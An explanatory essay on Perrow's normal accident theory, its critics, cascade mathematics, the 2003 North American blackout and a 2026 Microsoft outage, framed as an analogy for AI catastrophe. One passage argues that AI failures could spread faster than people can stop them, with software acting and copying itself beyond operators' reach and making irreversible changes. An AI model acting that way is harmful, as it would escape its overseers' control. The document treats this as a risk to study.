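# Tight coupling and fragility as an analogy for AI catastrophe

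## What is a normal accident, and why compare AI to one?

A normal accident, or system accident, is one in which several small failures interact in a way nobody foresaw and cause part or all of a system to fail. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed the term after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and explained it in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He argued that some systems will have such accidents sooner or later, however carefully people run them, because of how their parts connect. The parts affect one another in unplanned sequences that operators cannot see or readily understand, which Perrow called interactive complexity. The parts are also tightly coupled, meaning that there is no slack between them, so trouble in one quickly becomes trouble in the next.

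Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have used normal accident theory to argue that failures of AI systems could spread faster than people can stop them, and that the damage might be irreparable. The theory grew out of the events of one morning in a reactor's control room, and its terms are easiest to understand through those events.

### Three Mile Island

The plant had two separate water circuits. Water in the primary circuit flowed under pressure past the nuclear fuel and picked up its heat. In the steam generators, that heat passed to the secondary circuit, where it turned water into steam that drove the turbine. Pumps then returned water to the steam generators, and this feedwater carried the reactor's heat away.

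The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) dates the start of the accident to about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the main feedwater pumps of the plant's second unit stopped. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically. A reactor still gives off heat after it shuts down because the fission products in its fuel keep decaying. The plant had an auxiliary feedwater supply for such failures, with two separate lines, but closed valves blocked both. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, lists this blockage first among six human, design and mechanical failures.

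Pressure in the primary circuit rose at once. A relief valve opened to let out steam, as designed, and the pressure fell, but the valve then stuck open. The cooling water that covered the reactor's core kept escaping through the valve as steam.

The staff did not know this, because a light on their panel indicated that the valve was closed. The light registered the electrical command to close, not the valve's position. The staff also had no gauge for the water level over the core. A gauge had seemed unnecessary because the vessel around the core was always full in normal operation. They judged the level from the pressurizer, a tank that regulates pressure in the primary circuit, and assumed that if it held enough water, the core did too. But once pockets of steam had formed in the circuit, the pressurizer could read high while the core ran dry.

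The operators then made two decisions that caused the damage. They switched off the coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate because the pressure had fallen so far. They also cut back the flow of emergency cooling water into the primary circuit because it threatened to fill the pressurizer completely, which they had learned to avoid. The core was already short of water, but reducing the supply was sensible given what their instruments showed.

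The water level dropped, the core overheated and more than half of it melted. About two hours into the accident, a newcomer to the control room realized what the others had missed. Perrow argues in *Accidents, Normal*, a 2001 encyclopedia article, that without that insight the whole core could have melted and broken through the containment, the gas-tight shell that keeps radioactive material out of the atmosphere. The accident exposed the roughly 2 million people in the area to an average of about 1 millirem of extra radiation, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. The reactor never ran again, but the NRC reports no detectable effect on the health of workers or the public.

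### Component failures and system accidents

The NRC attributes the Three Mile Island accident to a combination of personnel error, design deficiencies and component failures. Investigators at the time routinely reached such conclusions. Perrow, who studied organisations, had never thought about industrial accidents when a US government commission asked him to take part in its inquiry, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*. Two years after the accident, he reviewed the industry's response in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*. He called the new training programme, better equipment and modified design "useful, if minor, steps".

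Perrow considered them minor because they treated each fault as the thing to fix. He counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators would have easily handled any one of them on its own. Together, the four produced a situation that no procedure covered, and the operators who cut back the emergency water were following their training. The plant's designers had not imagined that pockets of steam could produce misleading information, or that the zirconium around the fuel could react with water.

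Perrow also objects that investigators reason backwards from an accident. They find conditions A and B at the scene and blame those. They don't look at plants that had A and B but no accident, so they miss a further condition C, which may be the one that mattered.

On this basis Perrow divides accidents into two kinds. In a component failure accident, such as a dam giving way, a part fails and the consequences follow in an order that people can understand, even if they cannot stop it. In a system accident, two or more failures interact in ways that nobody could have anticipated in design, procedures or training, and the interaction defeats the safeguards. Component failure accidents are far more common, and Perrow thinks they are preventable. System accidents are rare, but he thinks nobody can rule them out in certain systems.

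"Normal" describes a property of the system, as mortality is a property of people, and does not mean that accidents are frequent. An Ohio University *Book Review* of *Normal Accidents* quotes the book's explanation: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, defines a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to play safe but the system fails anyway. The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 and the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011 do not qualify, because managers had ignored warnings or evaded rules. Nor does the 1984 gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. Three Mile Island fits the definition awkwardly. Perrow concedes that people at all levels of the company had apparently not tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he argues that an accident would have happened eventually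 even if they had.

An accident's type therefore doesn't predict how much harm it does. The classic system accident did no detectable harm to anyone's health, and the deadliest industrial accident on Perrow's list was avoidable.

### Complexity and coupling

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for components to interact in unplanned and unexpected ways, leading to sequences of events that people either cannot see or cannot immediately comprehend. Perrow lists several features that produce it: parts sit close together or depend on one shared part, feedback loops run between subsystems, controls interact with one another, and operators get their information indirectly, as they did when they read the level in the core off the level in another tank. A chemical plant that uses waste heat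 from one stage to warm an earlier stage is complex in this sense, because a fault can travel by a route unrelated to the order of production. Perrow calls the opposite kind of system linear. An assembly line is linear because a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end.

Tight coupling is about time and slack. Perrow gives it these marks:

- Processing cannot wait. Decay heat builds up in a reactor whether or not anyone has worked out what is wrong.
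- The steps come in a fixed order.
- Only one method will reach the goal.
- Supplies, equipment and staff have little to spare.
- The only buffers and substitutes are the ones that engineers built in beforehand.

In a loosely coupled system, people can improvise. When a teacher is ill, for example, a university can find another without having planned for it. A reactor's buffers have to be designed in, so they work only in situations the designers foresaw. The auxiliary feedwater at Three Mile Island was such a buffer, and it failed because its valves were closed. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a short notice of the book for people who work in health care, reduces tight coupling to the condition that a process, once started, must finish within a certain time. Many health care organisations are complex, but by this measure only hospitals are also tightly coupled.

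Complexity and tight coupling make each other worse, because operators of a complex system need time to find out what is happening and tight coupling leaves them without it. An article from the Rotman School of Management makes the same point with the example of someone who wants to call a time-out, work out what is going on and then fix it. People in loosely coupled organisations do this constantly.

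It is less clear whether tight coupling and interactive complexity are separate properties. Dulac and colleagues think that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity, because when every part of a system quickly affects many others, the parts will interact in ways nobody planned. Perrow treats the two as separate and cites the dam as evidence. Its parts are so tightly coupled that one failure causes the next, but anyone can follow the sequence.

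Because he treats them as independent, he can draw them as the two axes of a grid and place systems on it:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most factories | Universities |

A railway belongs in the same part of the grid as the dam. Trains share a track and cannot steer around one another, so a blockage soon stops the traffic behind it, but the cause is obvious. Most factories have more slack, since managers can halt the line, let stock pile up and restart. A university has many unexpected interactions and even values them, but a dean can delay or reverse a mistaken decision, and students can learn the same material another way. Only the reactor's corner of the grid combines surprising interactions with too little time to deal with them,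 and Perrow expects system accidents there.

Perrow's theory treats accidents as inevitable in systems with a certain structure, but engineers can sometimes change that structure and so move a system on the grid. The jet engine has simpler interactions than the piston engine it replaced. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once controllers could keep aircraft in narrow lanes with a set distance between them, which leaves time to correct a mistake. Perrow even says that many systems began as both complex and tightly coupled, and that almost all of them became more linear, more loosely coupled or both.

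### Who should be in charge

Perrow argues that systems that remain both complex and tightly coupled need central and local control at once, and that good management cannot remove this conflict. Tight coupling requires central control because events move fast and in a fixed order, only the top of the organisation can see the whole, and people who each see a part have no time to confer. But when small failures combine unexpectedly, as they can in a complex system, only the people nearest to them have a chance of understanding what has happened, and they need the freedom to act on it.

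An organisation can hardly centralise control and leave decisions to its operators at the same time. The operators at Three Mile Island followed a rule that others had set in advance, which is a form of central control, and the rule was wrong for a case its makers had not imagined. That does not mean each operator should decide when a reactor needs emergency cooling. Perrow found that risky systems fairly consistently erred towards too much central control, partly because designers and managers like to keep power at the top, but he grants that immediate, centralised responses also had advantages. He saw no clear solution short of massive redesign, which would make the systems much less efficient.

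### Abandon, scale back or redesign

Perrow distrusts backups, the usual remedy for an unreliable part, because each one is another component with its own ways to fail and its own connections to everything else. Dulac and colleagues consider him too pessimistic overall, but they agree on this point and cite the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the reactor as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

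Perrow's advice depends on how much harm the worst accident could do. If a single accident could kill hundreds of people or contaminate large areas of land, he wants society to abandon the system, scale it back sharply, or redesign it completely so that its interactions are more linear and its coupling looser. Collins reports in a review of the book, *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, that Perrow would ban both nuclear weapons and nuclear power. For other technologies, the benefits justify continued tinkering, as long as people accept that accidents will still occur.

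The redesign Perrow favours mostly consists of dividing a system into modules. Engineers assume that some parts will fail and separate the modules so that a failure in one does not spread to the others. They can also test each module by itself, whereas they have to test an integrated system as a whole. One of his more modest proposals is to move spent fuel from the top of nuclear plants, where a loss of power could set it off. He sees no engineering reason to store it there.

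Dangerous designs exist because safer ones cost more. Tight coupling allows high throughput and makes a system cheaper to run. Perrow notes that Canadian reactors are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. The American type descends from a safer naval design, which the power industry enlarged to gain economies of scale.

### From reactors to AI

Four more terms describe what happens after the first failures interact. A cascade is a chain of failures in which each makes the next more likely. Fragility is a system's tendency to suffer disproportionate harm once a shock passes a certain size. Resilience is the capacity to absorb a failure, keep essential functions going and recover. Reversibility is the ability to restore what a failure changed, at a bearable cost and in time to matter.

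Perrow came to think that he had neglected resilience. Before 1 January 2000, many people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would fail together and cause one another to fail. Widespread repairs prevented much of the trouble. Some cash machines, credit card systems and power plants did fail, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that the world was "not as tightly coupled as many of us thought". His theory fits a single hard-wired system, such as a reactor or an aircraft, but that system may be only loosely connected to others.

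Still, he had already included software failures in his list of newer risks, and the comparison with AI builds on that. The argument is that AI systems, together with the companies, markets and public services that rely on them, have or will soon have the same structure as a reactor, with many parts that interact in ways nobody can follow and little slack between them. How far that is true today is an empirical question. If the structure is similar, according to the argument, the failures should be too, with small faults combining into large accidents despite everyone's precautions. AI failures might also be worse, because software can act and copy itself faster than control room operators can read their dials, and some of the changes it makes may be irreversible.

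## Is normal accident theory right about the systems it was built on?

If complex, tightly coupled plants such as nuclear reactors do not have the accidents Perrow expected, then an analogy with those plants gives no reason to expect such accidents from AI. Sociologists and engineers have disputed Perrow's theory since the 1980s. Most accept that complexity and coupling matter but disagree about whether they make accidents inevitable.

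### Organisations that rarely fail

Whereas Perrow studied accidents, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that ran hazardous technology and seemed rarely to have accidents. These were US air traffic control, the navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and Pacific Gas and Electric, the Californian utility that runs the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. In *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, La Porte and Consolini (1991) noted that these organisations ran complex, tightly coupled technologies far more reliably than organisation theory predicted. The school that grew out of this work calls them high-reliability organisations.

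*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that flight operations at sea came closest to the "edge of the envelope" of everything the group studied, with the most extreme conditions and the greatest tension between safety and efficiency. The work is so complicated that nobody on or off the ship can know every task that keeps the aircraft flying safely, so the crew divides it among small groups. The formal hierarchy was steep, but daily work was surprisingly flexible. The researchers had expected strict procedure and a constant series of formal orders. They did not dismiss the idea of normal accidents, which they thought was as well grounded in experience as in theory.

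The high reliability school attributes safety to several practices, which Leveson, Dulac and colleagues set out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), a critical review of both theories. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking seaman may abort a landing. At least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, which stops aircraft as they land, and the officer in charge of flight operations oversees them. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, and his colleagues later described five habits of such organisations. Members look constantly for signs of failure, distrust simple explanations, watch ongoing work closely, prepare to recover from errors, and defer to whoever knows most about a problem. The last habit would ease the conflict Perrow saw between central and local control, because the hierarchy would run the ship in ordinary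 times and the people nearest the trouble would decide in a crisis.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also co-wrote the paper by Dulac and colleagues. In both papers, she and her co-authors argue that the Berkeley group picked the wrong systems to refute Perrow. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. They spaced aircraft out, divided the airspace into sectors and each flight into phases, and limited the handovers between them. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. Dulac and colleagues conclude that the good record of such systems seems to support Perrow.

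La Porte and Consolini also wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Organisations with that much knowledge are not interactively complex, so they fall outside Perrow's theory. This is compatible with what Rochlin and colleagues saw on the carriers, because a ship may have too many tasks for any one person to know and still produce few surprises if somebody understands each task well.

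The Berkeley group studied only organisations that succeeded, so it could not tell whether others with the same practices had accidents. This is the reverse of the weakness that Perrow found in accident investigations. Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Dulac and colleagues reply that most hazardous work could go wrong at any second of the day, so even an organisation with daily deaths might meet this criterion. They add that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other high-risk activities. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later retrospective on the project, concedes that the units originally studied may not have been representative of the larger organisations around them.

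The practices may not transfer easily either. The carriers were at peace when the researchers visited, so they could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. Their technology had changed slowly over decades. Companies that compete on new products rarely have either advantage. Good habits can also lapse. Aboard the US Navy submarine Greeneville, a sonar operator and a technician did not question their commanding officer, although their jobs required them to. According to APSF (2003), a newsletter on patient safety in anaesthesia, the crew lost its culture of reliability within hours.

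### Near-accidents with nuclear weapons

In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, the American political scientist Scott Sagan used accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces to compare normal accident theory with high-reliability theory. High-reliability theory emphasizes training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level. By Perrow's account, Sagan found it inadequate. Training in the nuclear forces was ineffective, people often failed to learn from accidents, and some of the lessons they did draw made matters worse.

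Part of Sagan's explanation was that the many organisations in the nuclear forces each had their own aims, and safety lost out to production pressures and "macho" values. He also stressed the limits of human reasoning. When staff come and go and nobody is sure what is happening, problems are matched with solutions almost at random, and small failures can combine in ways that hardly anyone could follow. Perrow took this as another reason why accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable.

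Perrow had a stake in the verdict, and Leveson and colleagues read the same evidence more cautiously. They admire Sagan's collection of near misses but think it could show either how lucky the United States had been or how well its defences worked, since no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. A near miss shows that some defences failed and another held. To tell luck from good design, we would need to know why the last defence held and whether it would hold again. Sagan's evidence is stronger against the claim that dangerous organisations learn from their mistakes, because repeated failures to learn count against it even if the weapons were well protected.

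### How many accidents qualify?

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has spent much of his career studying industrial accidents whose causes were fairly clear. The blog post *Safety and accident analysis* (2019) discusses one of his case studies, on the 1998 explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia. The explosion killed two workers and interrupted the state of Victoria's gas supply for two weeks.

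Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that Perrow's theory covers only a very small category of accidents and defines its terms so poorly that nobody can be sure which ones. He thinks the theory is wrong in some crucial respects and of very little use for policy. He also rejects attempts, such as Sagan's, to extend it with group interests and power, because he thinks these additions replace the theory. If rivalry between departments explains why people ignored a fault, the physical structure of the system explains less of the accident.

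Perrow's own exclusions support the charge that few accidents qualify as system accidents. Besides Chernobyl and Bhopal, he excludes the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in 1989. He writes that designers, managers and workers made large mistakes in all four cases, and that all four were clearly avoidable. He does find system accidents in chemical plants, aircraft and ships, some of them deadly, but he calls none of them catastrophic, even though his theory became famous as an account of catastrophe.

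Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, questions whether the theory explains its own founding example. He contrasts Perrow's technological explanation with one that blames management. The facts give the management explanation some support, since three of the four failures at the plant had happened before and managers could have learned from them. Perrow replies that even a diligent company would eventually have had an accident. That may be true, but Three Mile Island cannot show it, because the company running the plant was not diligent.

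Perrow instead concluded from Bhopal that it is very hard to have a catastrophe, even in an industry that has many serious accidents. Hundreds of chemical plants with similar potential had run for decades, and only Bhopal had a disaster on that scale. For a gas leak to kill thousands, there has to be a large amount of poison, an unlucky wind, people nearby who have had no warning, and a poor emergency response. The US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad, but each lacked at least one of the other conditions. When an explosion wrecked the chemical plant at Flixborough in England in 1974, it was a Saturday, so few workers were there and most of the townspeople were away shopping.

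### Reliable parts in unsafe systems

Leveson's main objection applies to both schools. She and her colleagues define reliability as the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over time and under given conditions, and safety as freedom from unacceptable losses. A system can have either property without the other. Engineers had calculated that reactors of the Chernobyl design would run for an average of 10,000 years between failures.

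The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows how reliable parts can together cause an accident. As the spacecraft descended towards Mars, it unfolded its legs, and the movement made the sensors send a burst of false signals. Engineers knew this would happen and did not regard it as a fault. The onboard software, as specified, treated the signals as a landing and shut off the engines, and the craft crashed. The legs, software and engines all worked correctly, but the designers had not considered how the legs and the software would affect each other.

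Perrow's definitions don't fit this case well because he describes accidents as interacting failures, and no part failed here. He also defines an accident as requiring damage to the system itself. Leveson and colleagues point out that this definition, taken literally, would exclude an event that killed hundreds of people but left the equipment intact.

They propose to treat safety as a problem of control. Engineers first identify the conditions that must always hold, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, or no power to a dangerous machine while its access door is open. Then they ask who or what enforces each condition, and how that person or device learns the state of the system. Accidents happen when the enforcement is inadequate, often because the controller's picture of the system no longer matches reality. This happened at Three Mile Island, where the operators cut back the cooling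 water because they believed the core was full.

This approach does not require anyone to foresee every sequence of events. Dulac and colleagues give the example of lifeboats, which save passengers whatever caused the ship to sink. Designers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, or shape connectors so that nobody can plug in the wrong cable. Such measures remove whole classes of accident, and many also make the system simpler. But people still have to recognise the hazard, even if they cannot list all the ways it might arise.

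The argument for the method is stronger than the evidence for it. Leveson's group modelled NASA's programme to return people to the Moon and found that trying to speed it up greatly harmed safety and shortened the schedule by less than 2 per cent, mainly because it caused extra rework. An early emphasis on safety improved both schedule and budget. These results come from the group's own simulations, not from comparing accident rates in organisations with and without the method.

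### Do backups help?

Sagan agreed with Perrow that safety devices can cause accidents, because each one adds parts and connections to a system. A device may also encourage people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. A backup provides much less protection than it appears to if it can fail for the same reason as the part it protects.

Two devices are much more likely to fail together if even a small share of their failures have a common cause. Suppose each device fails on 1 occasion in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1 occasion in 10,000. If a tenth of each device's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as cold or a shared design error, both fail on about 1 occasion in 1,000.

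Challenger had this problem. Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, with the second ring as a backup for the first. On the shuttle's last flight, the primary ring failed, which led the secondary ring to fail too. The backup had also made officials overconfident when they decided to launch in cold weather, because they believed the shuttle would survive even if the primary ring failed.

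The arresting gear on an aircraft carrier is a counterexample. If one sailor sets it wrongly, another can notice, and the pilot can usually go round again while the crew corrects it. The extra checks add little that the crew cannot understand. Leveson and colleagues argue that backups work well against random failures of single parts in a loosely coupled system, but do little against design errors in a complex and tightly coupled one, and can make matters worse. Perrow was right about the kind of system that concerned him, but he was wrong to treat backups as the main way to make it safer.

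### Can anyone test the theory?

Perrow's central prediction is hard to test because "inevitable" does not specify a rate. Let p be the chance of a system accident at a plant in any one year, and assume that the years are independent. The chance of at least one accident in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows for any p above zero. Over 40 years, a plant with a yearly risk of 1 in 100 has about a 33 per cent chance of an accident. At a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance is 0.4 per cent. Both plants would eventually have an accident if they ran indefinitely, but a government might sensibly license the second and refuse the first.

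Leveson and colleagues instead compare industries and find that their accident records do not match Perrow's grid. Commercial aircraft are in the same corner as nuclear reactors but have a remarkably low accident rate, while mining is far from that corner and has always been dangerous. They also cite the poor record of refineries and chemical plants against Perrow, arguing that he classed manufacturing as low risk. That example is weak, because he put chemical plants in the same corner as reactors.

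Perrow also defends his theory on mining by attributing most mining accidents to component failures, which it does not claim to predict. Total accident counts are therefore the wrong measure. But this defence requires separating component failure accidents from system accidents. Leveson and colleagues observe that, by Perrow's definitions, the two differ only in whether people could have anticipated the sequence of failures. Investigators have to judge that after the accident, when most sequences look more obvious than they did before.

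Total counts also combine different kinds of harm. A teddy bear factory would be safer than a refinery no matter how many hidden interactions it had, because it contains nothing that can poison a town. Leveson and colleagues therefore want to compare designs with the same hazard. They also object that Perrow gave each industry a single place on the grid, although engineers can build reactors or spacecraft with very different amounts of coupling.

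Perrow himself also admitted, in a footnote to his grid, that he may have inferred some systems' complexity and coupling from a rough idea of how often they had system accidents. If so, the grid partly assumes what it should explain. He suggested collecting data with more rigorous concepts and testing systems he had not included. Two decades after the book, in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, Sammarco (2005) still noted criticism that the theory lacked criteria for quantifying complexity, and tried to supply an engineering version.

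Some of the few numbers come from oil refineries. In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) studied 70 refineries in the United States from 1993 to 1997. He found a statistically significant relationship between the resources available to a refinery and the number of times it accidentally released hazardous substances (p = 0.01). If no relationship existed, data showing one at least this strong would turn up in about 1 in 100 samples. The p-value does not measure the size of the effect. *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, a study of a sample of the same size over the same years, allowed for differences in complexity and coupling. It found that resources were also related to the plants' safety incident rates, but that capital spending on health, safety and the environment was not related to either outcome.

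Wolf's title claims more than this evidence supports. Spare resources are one form of slack, so the result is relevant to coupling, but it does not show that coupling and complexity together produce system accidents. Chemical releases are also a poor measure of system accidents. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, reviewed a decade of refinery reports on about 7,600 accidental releases and found that about half were attributed to equipment failure. Many of these were probably the ordinary component failures that Perrow thought people could prevent. Wolf suggests that tight coupling may result from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. If he is right, Perrow's structural explanation and Hopkins's managerial one overlap, because managers partly create the structure.

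### A claim about difficulty

Even Leveson and colleagues call Perrow's basic argument about complexity "obvious and correct". When a system has too many possible interactions for engineers to analyse or test before use, some design errors will remain, and operators will find a crisis harder to manage.

The theory's most defensible claim is therefore that, of two designs with the same hazard, the one with more hidden interactions and less slack will be harder to make safe. This claim cannot be used to predict when an accident will happen or how large it will be, and two plants in the same industry can differ in how hard they are to make safe. Applying the claim to AI requires specifying what harm a particular system could do, which interactions its designers and operators cannot see, and how much time people would have to respond. A good case on those points would justify extra caution or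 a different design, but it would not show that a catastrophe was inevitable.

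## How does a small failure spread through a whole system?

How far a failure spreads in a tightly coupled system depends on how it travels. Some failures spread like an infection, from a failed part to its neighbours. Others spread because the surviving parts must take over the failed parts' work. In both cases, the links between parts can contain a failure as well as spread it.

### Contagion

Suppose each failure causes m further failures on average. The first failure then causes an average of m more, those cause m², and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total number of failures, counting the first, is 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m). That total is 2 when m is 0.5, 10 when m is 0.9, and 100 when m is 0.99.

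The same increase in m therefore raises the expected total far more when m is close to 1. An increase of 0.09 takes the total from 2 to about 2.4 if m starts at 0.5, but from 10 to 100 if m starts at 0.9. Engineers who have seen only short chains of failures cannot assume that chains will stay short if they add a few more connections.

When m reaches 1, the sum is no longer finite. Above 1, a chain may continue until too few working parts are left to sustain it, but it may also die out by chance. Suppose each failure causes 1.5 further failures on average, and the number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. About 42 per cent of chains will still die out by chance. A small failure that died out is therefore weak evidence that the system is safe.

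The formula treats m as fixed, but m is rarely constant. It falls when people isolate the failed parts and rises when each failure puts more strain on the remaining parts.

### Load shifting

In a simple example, ten power lines share a load equally. Each can carry 100 units and carries 80. If two lines fail, the other eight have to carry all 800 units, or 100 each, and they hold. If three fail, the remaining seven have to carry about 114 each, and they all fail too. If each line starts at 95 units, losing one is enough to bring down the rest, because the other nine then have to carry about 106 each.

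In general, n equal lines, each with load L and capacity C, survive the loss of k lines if k is no greater than n(1 − L/C). The share of lines that can fail safely equals the share of capacity that is spare. In the example, the first two failures do no further damage, but a third makes all the remaining lines fail. This fragility is hard to see coming because a line at 95 per cent of its capacity delivers power just as well as one at 80 per cent. The line at 95 per cent also earns its owner more.

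Operators can also stop this kind of cascade by cutting demand. With three lines gone, they can save the other seven by disconnecting customers who use 100 units. With four gone, they have to disconnect customers who use 200 units, and the required cut grows with every further failure.

The example assumes that the load spreads evenly. On a real grid, power follows the physical paths open to it, and some lines pick up much more than others.

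### The blackout of August 2003

The largest blackout in North American history at the time began with overgrown trees and a stalled computer program in Ohio. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs it almost second by second.

At 14:14, the alarm software stopped working at FirstEnergy, the utility that served the area around Cleveland and Akron. Nobody can watch a whole power network at once, so operators rely on alarms to direct their attention. FirstEnergy's operators did not know that their alarms had failed, so they took the silence to mean that all was well. At 14:41, the server that ran the software failed and automatically transferred its programs, including the stalled alarm program, to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had solved the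 problem, but they did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still not working.

The grid itself was sound until then. At 15:05, it could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. Over the next 36 minutes, three of FirstEnergy's main 345-kilovolt lines touched trees and shut down:

| Time | Line | Load when it failed |
|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | Harding-Chamberlin | 44% of its rating |
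| 15:32 | Hanna-Juniper | 88% of its rating |
| 15:41 | Star-South Canton | 93% of its emergency rating |

The Task Force blames the three line failures on trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow into the space beneath the lines, so the failures had a common cause. Power lines sag as they heat up, which may have contributed. Load shifting made matters worse, because the second line's failure raised the load on the third from an estimated 82 per cent of its normal rating to 120 per cent.

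Other people could see that something was wrong. American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, phoned several times about a line the two companies shared. FirstEnergy's operators replied that they had no alarms and saw no problem. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant called three times to report voltage swings. Shortly before 16:00, FirstEnergy's staff still thought the trouble was elsewhere and that "AEP must have lost some major stuff".

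After three main 345-kilovolt lines failed, power moved onto the smaller 138-kilovolt lines, and sixteen of those eventually failed too. Many were so overloaded that they sagged into whatever was below them. One carried at least 160 per cent of its normal load for about 20 minutes before it failed at 16:05:55. Two seconds later, Sammis-Star, another 345-kilovolt line, shut down without touching anything. Its protective relay, a device that disconnects a line when it detects a fault, had measured high current and low voltage. These usually indicate a short circuit, but this time overload caused them.

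The Task Force concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout before this point by disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron. Its modelling suggests that FirstEnergy would have needed to disconnect at most 1,000 megawatts before 15:41 to save Sammis-Star. The company had no automatic system for this, and its operators did not try it by hand because they did not understand how much they had already lost.

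For about three minutes after Sammis-Star failed, the grid settled into a new balance each time it lost a line. Then two more main lines in Ohio shut down within eight seconds of each other, and large surges of power began to flow around Lake Erie. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had stopped. The slow phase in Ohio had lasted an hour, but the blackout spread across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario in about seven minutes.

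Safety devices accounted for much of this speed. Many lines had backup relays that detected faults far beyond the line itself, in case a nearer relay failed to act. Like the relay on Sammis-Star, these treated overload as a fault, and they disconnected lines to protect them just when the rest of the network depended on them. The Task Force found that the relays greatly expanded and accelerated the blackout, though they did not cause it. Without them, each line might have stayed in service for another 20 to 30 minutes, which could have given people time to act.

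The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

The blackout was a cascade in a tightly coupled system, but it does not fit Perrow's definition of a normal accident well, because people had not tried very hard to be safe. FirstEnergy had not done the studies that would have revealed how vulnerable the Cleveland area was, and the Task Force considered the blackout preventable. But the company's tree trimming was about average for the industry, and the interaction between a dead alarm and three tree contacts was hard to foresee, even though each fault was ordinary.

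### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed around the world, along with services that depended on it. The fault was in the gateway, a set of servers that traffic passes through to reach Microsoft 365, the company's office software. ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026) quotes a statement by Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, summarising the causes.

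The first cause was a defect in a fix that Microsoft began installing on the gateway servers in July. Under certain loads, processes inside a server competed for the same resource until the server stopped responding. The defect was worst on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had tested mainly on weaker ones. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

The second was extra traffic. Microsoft has two independent gateways of different design, so a service can switch if one has problems. About fifteen hours before the outage, the chat and meeting service Teams switched to the gateway that Exchange Online was using. The third was that nearly 14 per cent of that gateway's capacity was out of service because of an unrelated fault the day before. If the other servers shared the work equally, this raised the load on each by about 16 per cent. ITPro's *Microsoft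 365 outage* (2026) quotes Lamanna as saying the missing capacity had "no impact on its own".

Together, the three conditions triggered the defect, and the failure then spread by load shifting. Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026) describes how Microsoft's traffic system redirected requests from servers that had stopped to servers that still worked. This normally keeps a service running, but here it overloaded the working servers, which had the same defect. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the affected gateway servers were unresponsive, although El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) gives that figure for North America only. If four fifths of a group of servers fail and their traffic moves to the rest, each remaining server has to handle five times its usual share.

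Microsoft had also built barriers to keep a failure inside one group of servers. International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that they did not hold and that the Exchange Online outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. Microsoft spent about three hours of that time establishing that the problem was the number of missing servers and not a spike in traffic. Engineers then had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply a patch, restart it again and put it back. Some British hospitals cancelled operations, and one consultancy estimated the losses at about $7 billion. But Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages.

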